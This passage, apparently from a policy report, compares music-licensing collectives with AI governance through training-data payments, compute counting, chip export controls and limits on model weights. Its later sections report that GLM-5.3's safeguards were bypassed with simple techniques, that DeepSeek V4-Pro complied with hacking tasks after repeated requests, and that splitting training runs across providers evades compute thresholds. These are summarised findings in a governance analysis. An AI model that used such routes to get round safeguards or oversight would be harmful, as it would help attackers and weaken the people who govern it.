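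A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens long, so it would earn $8.87. If the society kept 10 per cent for its costs and the author split the rest equally with her publisher, she would get $3.99. An article of 1,000 tokens would earn less than seven cents. To pay $3,000 per book, as the *Bartz* settlement did, and the same rate per token for all other text, the pool would have to hold about $338 billion.

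Critics of licensing can fairly say that payments as small as $8.87 would neither support authors nor justify the expense of finding them. If the society spent $10 identifying and paying an author, it would spend more than she received. The Mechanical Licensing Collective has had years to match old royalties to songs and still holds much of the money, even though each recording came with a code. Web pages often have no named owner, which would make matching harder.

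The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that all the text in a training set is paid for, though. Much of it consists of forum posts, product listings and other text whose writers never expected to earn anything from it. Payments would look much more like ordinary royalties if they went to fewer works. If a society paid only for professional works, and these made up 5 per cent of the tokens, the book would earn $177 from the same pool. If the whole $1 billion went to the 482,000 books in the *Bartz* settlement, each would get about $2,075.

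Limiting the pool in this way means deciding who is a professional. Existing societies admit people with a minimum repertoire, but an amateur whose careful answers on a programming forum improved a model more than a novel did would have good reason to complain if excluded. Token counts also reward length, so an author paid by the token could have an AI system write her a thousand more books, much as Michael Smith did with AI-generated songs.

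### Tracing an output to its sources

A collecting society could pay more fairly if it knew how much each work had influenced a model or an output. Working this out is called attribution, and current methods do some parts of it much better than others.

Finding copied text is the easiest part of tracing a model's output to its training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's models and within seconds finds passages that appear word for word in that model's training data. The method resembles audio fingerprinting. It requires access to the training data, which the institute publishes and most commercial developers do not. It also misses any influence that doesn't reproduce exact wording, which probably includes most of what a model learns from a novel.

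Measuring a work's influence more generally requires comparing the model with one that never saw the work. In principle, a developer could retrain the model without one book and see how much worse it became. Doing this for a million books would take a million training runs, and the results could still be misleading. Suppose two encyclopaedias contain the same fact, and a correct answer that uses the fact earns $10. If the developer removes only one encyclopaedia, the model still learns the fact from the other, so each seems to have contributed nothing, even though removing both would lose the full $10.

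The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a work's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the works. The encyclopaedia added first contributes $10 and the one added second contributes nothing, so each averages $5. But the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each extra work, and 30 works have more than a billion. The method also rewards duplication, like that of the Spanish composers who registered slightly altered pieces as new works. If one publisher put nine copies of its encyclopaedia online and the society counted each as a separate work, that publisher would get $9 of the $10.

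Researchers therefore estimate influence without retraining, by calculating how a small change in a training passage's weight would alter the model's output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) applied this method to a model with eight billion parameters and a collection of 160 billion tokens. The passages that most influenced an answer often did not state the relevant fact, and an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that did. The collection was about 1 per cent the size of one with 15 trillion tokens. More computing power can help with larger collections, but the society would still have to decide whether to pay the source that stated the fact or the one that most influenced the answer.

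Sources should be easier to trace for AI systems that search the web before answering, since these systems can record which pages they retrieve. Kochetkov cites a 2026 finding by Hardinges and Bejan that more than 30 per cent of answers from leading systems of this kind named no source. Other researchers he quotes attribute such gaps partly to design choices. A legal duty to keep and disclose a record of retrieved pages might therefore improve attribution considerably for these systems without any new technique.

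Kochetkov coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that gave authors a general right to acknowledgement when a developer trains on their works. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but authors cannot inspect the data to check it. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) cautions that a deal between an AI company and a record label does not show where all the training data came from, or that the musicians consented or received fair pay.

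Collecting societies might reply that they have never needed perfect measurement, citing BMI's proxy data and the levies on blank discs. A society could divide AI money by book sales, library loans or journal subscriptions, and most authors might accept it. This reply seems right about paying people. But BMI's proxies estimate a definite quantity, the number of times each song was played, so critics can at least test them by sending someone to a bar. There is no agreed quantity for a proxy to estimate in AI training.

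Under the German proposal, payment would not depend on recognising a work in an output, so the societies would receive money with no record of which works were used and would have to divide it by rule. Large members would then have a strong incentive to influence that rule.

### Treaties and trained models

A law that forced copyright owners to license their works would also have to satisfy the Berne Convention's "three-step test", which limits the exceptions countries may make to copyright. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer considers whether a statutory licence for AI training would pass this test.

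A licence that covers nearly every work does not seem to be a special case, a phrase that a World Trade Organization panel has read as requiring a clear and narrow exception. But countries have kept exceptions for private copying, which also cover vast numbers of works, so a tightly defined purpose might be enough. The second condition is easier to meet if the licence covers only the copying done during training, because one work among so many earns very little from it. The figure of nine dollars for a book, otherwise awkward for supporters of licensing, therefore helps their case here. A licence that also covered outputs would be less likely to meet this condition, since outputs can compete with the originals. Fair payment could satisfy the third condition, but perhaps not if owners lost all power to exclude uses they found objectionable.

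A licence narrow enough to satisfy the treaty would leave developers open to claims over outputs that reproduce a work, and no known technique removes that risk entirely. A licence covering only training would have helped Suno little, since the court also objected to what its model stored and produced.

An extended collective licence fits the treaty better, because owners can opt out. Within the EU, though, a national scheme would have to operate alongside the exception for text and data mining. A novelist would go through these steps:

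1. If she does nothing, developers may mine her lawfully accessible novel under the exception and pay her nothing.
2. If she reserves her rights, developers need permission, and the extended licence can supply it.
3. If she doesn't want that either, she has to opt out a second time.

An owner who wants to be paid must therefore first object. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* calls this a double opt-out, and adds that a national licence would apply in only one country, although AI training crosses borders. A developer that had already paid a publisher directly might also have to pay the society for the same works.

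Opting out after training raises a more basic problem. A bar can stop playing a song immediately, but a model's weights do not store a novel as a separate file that the developer could delete. Removing the novel's influence is very hard without retraining the whole model. Spain's draft decree gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but did not explain how this would apply to models already on the market. A more realistic rule might require the developer to apply each opt-out to the next model it trains and to pay the owner for the current one until it is retired. This would still give the owner much less than full withdrawal, because the current model would stay in use.

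Wolters Kluwer prefers technical systems to new compulsory schemes. Online advertising already handles billions of tiny transactions a day, and a similar system could hold standard licence terms, record opt-outs and log use. Developers could then quickly find a work's owner and price. The system would not determine what a work had contributed to a model, a question that doesn't arise when advertising exchanges sell banner space.

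### Better paid and selling less

Compensation may also change how many works creators sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an online marketplace that sells both human and AI-generated work, such as Shutterstock, which sells photographs and generates images.

The model has two creators, one of whom makes better work. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line with a creator at each end, and a customer values a picture less the further it is from her own taste. An AI picture can match her taste exactly. The marketplace trains its AI on both creators' work, and the AI would bring in no revenue without such training. The marketplace sets one price for human pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator receives a share of her own sales, has a fixed cost of staying in the marketplace,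 and takes her training data with her if she leaves.

Luo and colleagues compare two rules. The first requires creators to let the marketplace train on their work without payment. The second lets them opt out and splits a share of the AI revenue equally among those who contribute. The table applies the values from one of their illustrations to 1,000 customers, with prices scaled to dollars and creators receiving 30 per cent. Incomes are shown before creators' costs.

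| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |

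Without payment for data, the weaker creator stays only if her own sales cover her cost, which is $516 here. The marketplace would lose her data if she left, so it keeps human pictures cheap enough for her to make those sales. Once she has a share of the AI revenue, the marketplace can raise the price of human pictures and send her customers to the AI without losing her data. She then earns almost fifteen times as much, even though she sells no pictures. The AI's quality and price are the same under both rules, so neither explains the difference.

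When the marketplace pays for data, the benefit customers get beyond what they spend falls from about $6,200 to $280, and the marketplace's profit falls from about $42,900 to $38,900. With these numbers, the marketplace would pay only if the law required it, but it can prefer to pay when creators' costs are higher. Total benefits, including everyone's profits, are always higher with payment because more customers get pictures that match their tastes.

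Luo and colleagues also relax some of the assumptions. The weaker creator still loses all her sales if directing the AI takes moderate effort, but customers return to her if it takes a great deal. If the better creator's work is sufficiently superior, the result also holds when the weaker creator's data adds almost nothing to the AI, as long as the two split the money equally. If the marketplace instead pays according to how much each creator's data improves the AI, the weaker creator may earn too little to stay.

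The result depends on one company setting the price of both human and AI work, as a picture marketplace does. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, and a collecting society's licence would not give it that power. A novelist also has less bargaining power to lose, because she could not remove her earlier books from a trained model by ceasing to publish. The two creators in the example each receive 15 per cent of the AI revenue, but an author could not live on an $8.87 share of a billion-dollar pool. For the large training licences that societies are planning, the result is better read as a warning that paying creators and preserving their market are separate aims.

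Its warning may apply more closely to Germany's proposal, under which owners get money from the pool only if they release their works for training. An owner might rationally accept and earn more than before, but lose readers. Whether this would happen depends on the size of the payment and on who sets the price of her books. Reports of the proposal give no rate.

### Conditions on what a model does

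An owner who licenses her work voluntarily can attach almost any condition to it, and could in principle forbid a developer to sell its model to armies or release the weights. The conditions in current licences instead serve owners' financial interests. The Copyright Clearance Center's annual licence restricts AI use to the company that bought it, which protects publishers' sales to everyone else. STIM requires tracing software so that its members can track revenue. Of these schemes, STIM's comes closest to supervising a working model, and its tracing requirement might interest a safety institution as a precedent for making access depend on continuous reporting.

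The compulsory proposals offer less control over access. Under India's plan, copyright owners could not refuse a developer for any reason. Germany would require companies offering models in the EU to prove that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever the models were trained. This is a real condition of market entry, but it covers only how the developer obtained its data, so a provider that complied and paid could still offer a dangerous model.

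A refusal would also have little effect unless a great many owners joined in. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and losing six would not have stopped it. A society with a very large repertoire, such as ASCAP in 1940, could do more, though broadcasters then found other music. An AI developer can fall back on public-domain works, text from its users and the output of other models. Data that is dangerous because of what it contains, such as some data on pathogens, may have fewer substitutes, but its owners seldom belong to a collecting society.

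Courts can impose stronger sanctions than the societies' licences do. The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs in its models in Germany and offering them to the public there, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation or up to six months' detention. The order applies to models that have already been trained, when an ordinary opt-out would come too late. However, it protects only six melodies. Suno could comply by making sure its models no longer contained or reproduced them, and the order would not restrict what else users did with the software.

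## Counting and conditioning compute

Suno could easily have trained its music generator without the six songs in the Munich case, but it needed a great deal of computing power. A developer who cannot get chips has fewer alternatives than one who cannot license songs, and most proposals to govern AI through hardware are based on this difference.

### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue first that, for the most advanced AI models, compute matters more than other inputs. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and connecting more chips.

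They also argue that controlling compute is feasible, because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain. Large amounts are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many developers were using in 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building needs permits and a power supply. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. Anyone can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

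Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data and finished models on each property:

| Property | Compute | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

### 4.4 million chip-hours

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token of training text. Two of the six run the model on the token, and four work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

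6 × 70,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A cloud company charges by the chip-hour, so this figure needs converting. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give the formula that a provider could use: peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the peak for an H100 at 16-bit precision, and that utilisation is 40 per cent:

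10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 1.44 × 10^18 = 4.375 million chip-hours

A developer with 6,000 chips would need about 30 days. At $2 a chip-hour, an assumed price, the bill would be $8.75 million.

The weakest assumption is the utilisation. Meta reported using 6.4 million H100 hours to train its Llama 3 model of this size on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens, which implies utilisation of about 27 per cent.

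### What the bill leaves out

A cloud provider's billing records show which account rented the chips, for how long, and the chips' type and location. These records are better evidence than most of what collecting societies work with, such as a streaming service's own logs, which determine how much it owes. A cloud provider earns money from the hours it bills, so it has no reason to leave any out of its bills. It might leave hours out of a report to a regulator if it could lose a customer over the report, so an auditor would want to compare the report with the bills.

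The bill does not show how many operations the chips performed. At 20 per cent utilisation, 4.375 million chip-hours come to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100, and 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.26 × 10^25. The European Union's main threshold for regulating AI models is 10^25, so a customer with this bill could have trained a model well below the threshold or one above it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring utilisation where possible, and otherwise assuming a default figure or inferring the number of operations from power consumption.

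The purpose of the work is harder to establish. Six thousand chips running for a month might train one large model or ten small ones, answer a chatbot's users, or simulate the weather. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes software that can use a provider's records to distinguish training from other work, but the software becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the training over several providers. The records also omit any chips the customer owns.

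### Efficiency, long answers and smuggled chips

A count of operations measures the computation used in training, and developers keep getting more from the same amount. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly half as many as in the example, even though V3 has more than nine times as many parameters.

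Suppose training efficiency doubles every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2029, so a threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover it. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then have to deal with many more developers, most of them harmless. Compute would be as easy to count as before, but it would be a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

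Developers can train a model on chips spread across several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that distributed training can, at extra cost, get around every existing or proposed compute threshold, and recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes and inspections. A register of who owns each chip is therefore more useful than a search for large power bills.

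Developers can also make a trained model perform better by letting it work longer on each answer. The example model needs about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 in total, for each token it produces. A million tokens of reasoning, as much text as seven or eight books, would take 1.4 × 10^17 operations. Even at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, that is about one chip-hour, while training takes more than four million. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could look for unusual patterns of this kind of use, but leaves uncertain whether a dangerous user would need enough compute to stand out. Sastry and colleagues had already accepted that compute is a weak tool for governing small-scale uses.

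Smuggling is the most serious problem for excludability. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each were as fast as an H100 and all of them could be connected, they could train the example model in under ten hours. The chips presumably have many different owners, so nobody is likely to do this, but the quantity is large enough to matter. Whoever holds a smuggled chip can still stop other people from using it, but that holder is someone the controls were meant to exclude.

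The supply chain is also much less concentrated at the end where smugglers operate. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Germany could collect its levy on tape recorders from a handful of manufacturers because each machine had to be charged only once, whereas an export control has to keep working after the sale.

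### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters must apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse no matter how much the buyer offers to pay. ASCAP's consent decree does not allow ASCAP to refuse licences in this way.

Until recently a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in a third country. In November BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country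 under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned companies.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but none is law yet.

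### Customer checks

A licence is useful only if the seller knows who the customer is. BIS guidance tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and to investigate any they find. Exporters must not protect themselves by avoiding information about a customer, for example by telling sales staff not to discuss what the chips are for. But a company that sells chips to a reseller is generally not liable for what the reseller does with them unless it knew what the reseller planned.

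Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to make stricter checks in high-risk cases by tracing a buyer's owners and comparing them with lists of restricted companies. They acknowledge that a sophisticated buyer can set up a front company with a plausible need for chips. The check also takes place before the sale, so it cannot show what happens afterwards.

The November rule gives cloud companies a strong reason to investigate their customers, because whether their chips need a licence depends on where each large customer's parent company is based. One objection to a broader duty to identify customers is that it would conflict with privacy rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a less intrusive proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's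 data or code.

Such checks would miss some of the most worrying users. Avellar and Grunewald note that developing weapons of mass destruction may not take an exceptional amount of compute, so a determined group might get enough at home or from smugglers.

### Reporting thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, and the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. These rules have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training that used more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

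The example model, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, is below both thresholds. Training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would put it over the European one. Crossing a threshold brings duties but is not in itself grounds for refusing anyone compute. The developer reports the compute total, much as a broadcaster reports its own use of music, and a cloud company's records would help to check it.

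### Finding out where a chip is

One way to check whether an exported chip is still where it should be is to send an inspector to the data centre to read the serial numbers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the participants prepared for such a visit by setting up non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.

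A chip can also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip uses a secret cryptographic key to identify itself in its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Real connections are slower and less direct. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could interfere with the timing or take over a server, and that the method cannot track a chip while it is packed in a crate. They estimate that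 the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

They also suggest that BIS select chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to bring them to a place such as an American embassy. Suppose a company bought 1,000 chips and smuggled 100 of them abroad. If BIS asked for 20, the chance that none of those 20 had been smuggled would be about 12 per cent. Random checks work better for smuggled chips than for harmful uses of a model, because a smuggled chip usually stays missing, while a harmful use may last only an hour.

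No American law yet requires location checks on all exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would make the Commerce Department require them or some alternative. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the committee's text lets the department choose "periodic" inspections instead. She adds that owners can prepare if they know when inspectors are coming. The alleged Super Micro scheme suggests that this concern is justified.

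The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It has given no start date.

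### What a joint body could add

Avellar and Grunewald take their precedents from nuclear inspection and banking, so any comparison with music licensing is by analogy. Chip-hours are much easier to count than songs played in a bar, because the seller records them automatically and doesn't need proxy data. But songwriters pooled their rights mainly because there were too many of them to deal with every user, and a few large cloud companies don't have that problem. Their services are also substitutes, since a developer who rents from Microsoft doesn't need to rent from Amazon too. Cournot's argument about copper and zinc therefore gives them no reason to pool, and a joint price would only end competition between them.

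A joint body would need another justification, and the most promising is that it could add up each customer's use across providers. A developer could train a model for a month with one company, copy the partly trained weights and continue with another. If it divided a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations equally among three providers, each would see 4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold. Only somebody with all three records could see that the total was above the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald propose an information-sharing system for this purpose, modelled on the one American financial institutions use to detect fraud. Their system would face a version of the Mechanical Licensing Collective's matching problem, because three accounts in different names may belong to one customer.

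Shared refusals could make an even bigger difference. Suppose each of five providers independently has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous applicant. If they don't share their decisions, he can try them one after another, and the chance that at least one gives him access is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. If the first refusal binds the rest, he gets access only if the first provider he approaches fails to recognise him, which has a 20 per cent chance.

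Wrongly refusing honest customers would do more harm if providers shared their refusals. If one provider wrongly refuses 2 per cent of its honest customers, nearly all of those refused can now go elsewhere. Under shared refusals, those 20 in every 1,000 would lose access to every provider. They would need a quick appeal to an independent reviewer, and the body would need to give reasons, as a German collecting society must when it refuses a licence. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers also risk breaking antitrust law.

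Common terms would stop customers from choosing the most lenient provider. But a government can impose such terms itself, as BIS already does for chips under its jurisdiction, which weakens the case for a private body. BIS has difficulty with enforcement, and Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. They would have private auditors do much of the checking, though no system for accrediting them exists yet. A joint body that counted chip-hours and let BIS decide which customers to refuse would fit this plan fairly well.

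### Privacy and market power

A record of how much compute each developer rents is commercially valuable. A sudden rise in one company's chip-hours might reveal that it is training a new model, months before the announcement. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop AI models, so a body they controlled could reveal their rivals' plans to them. Sastry and colleagues count such leaks among the main risks of governing compute, along with threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power. They recommend excluding small-scale users. The joint body could also collect only each customer's identity, type of chip and number of hours, and not share these details with its members.

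Compliance would burden small providers more than large ones. If the checks cost every provider $1 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 million would spend 10% of it on them, while one with revenue of $100 billion would spend 0.001%. Large providers might therefore support strict rules partly because small ones could not afford them.

Nvidia's tracking requirement shows that a dominant supplier can impose conditions without any joint body. The conditions may well be sensible, given the scale of smuggling. But a neocloud that objects to them has no equivalent of the rate court where a bar can challenge ASCAP's fees, and it has few other places to buy its chips.

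## Model weights and hazardous data

Model weights and datasets are files, so they can be copied while the original stays in place, whereas a smuggled chip can be in only one place at a time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection can download in about three and a half hours. Dangerous training data can be far smaller. For example, the genomes of 110 viruses, at 30,000 letters each, would fit in an email attachment. An institution has to refuse people before they get a copy of either kind of file, because it cannot withhold the file afterwards.

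### Hosted access and released weights

When a developer keeps its weights private and hosts the model itself, the server checks which account sent each request, and software screens the request and the answer for dangerous content. The developer logs the exchange, bills for it, and can close the account. It can also sell access to the same weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas such as cyberattacks, while Anthropic sells Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

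A developer that publishes its weights gives up these controls permanently, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because the model refused hacking tasks only occasionally and complied when they asked again a few times.

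Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs hardware to run it. The weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips, which would cost $40 an hour to rent at $2 a chip-hour. Most people will find it easier to use a company that already hosts the model, and Willison counted seven offering it through one marketplace. These companies can log requests and close accounts, as Moonshot can. But if one company refuses a user, he can try another. He can also rent the chips and run his own copy, which only controls on chips could prevent. Smaller models don't need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best existing models within about a year.

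### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Instead, through Project Glasswing, the company offered it to organisations that defend important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026). LLM Reference, a website that compares models, lists roughly 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

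Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the partners who already had the preview. Security teams and life scientists now apply for the restricted abilities through separate verification programmes. OpenAI has a project for defenders called Daybreak, which *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) mentions alongside Glasswing.

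Anthropic has cut the price of Mythos by 68% but kept the vetting, which customers cannot avoid by paying more. LLM Reference lists the preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

A developer can also withdraw a hosted model from people already using it, which it cannot do with published weights. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it.

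Anthropic's logs of Mythos requests are incomplete. It keeps requests for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them for safety, but some security customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data, and that agreement still applies for now. Anthropic has to rely more on having vetted these customers properly. It plans a system that would store the records on the customer's own infrastructure and check them there automatically. The customer would then hold the records, as a streaming service does, but would not be the only one to examine them.

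### How long a refusal lasts

Vetting keeps people away from a capability only until they can download something equally good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay using an index of general ability. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, which would make the real lags longer.

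The lag in cybersecurity is larger. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

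There is now a direct comparison for Glasswing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in which both models tried to break into simulated computer networks. They did about equally well on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June, so somebody it turned away could download a rough equivalent about five months later. The models performed similarly even though, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

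Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. A competitor's test deserves some caution, but outsiders reached similar conclusions about the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the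 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to restrict such abilities. He seems to have been right about where open-weight models were heading, but a few months early. The strongest one AISI had tested by July matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on individual hacking tasks but did worse on whole networks. Defenders with access to Mythos could use the months before open-weight models catch up, though how much the delay helps depends on what they do with it. Five months would protect a hospital that installs security updates within two months, but not one that takes a year.

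### What the licences forbid

A developer that publishes weights can still attach a licence to them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, as Willison quotes it, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3 adds that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. These clauses protect Moonshot's reputation and income.

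Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids uses such as warfare and weapons development. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot from a Llama model. Meta said this violated its policy. But the researchers already had the weights, so Meta could not cut off their access, and a lawsuit in China would have been unlikely to succeed.

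Licences are more useful against large hosting companies, which have customers and assets to lose if they are sued. Moonshot's separate agreement could require hosts to check who their users are, much as STIM requires AI companies to use tracing software. This wouldn't affect people running copies on their own machines, because the developer can't detect them, just as GEMA couldn't detect people taping records at home.

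### The five tests

Hazardous data that only a few laboratories hold is easier to control than published weights, but harder to control than a hosted model:

| Test | Hosted model | Released weights | Data held by a few laboratories | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users need it | Yes, for the hardest tasks | Yes, if they can't get hosted access | Yes, for some specialised models | Yes, for some specialised models |
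| A few hands control it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Someone can detect its use | Usually, from logs | Only if the user goes through a host | When someone asks for a copy, but seldom later | Seldom |
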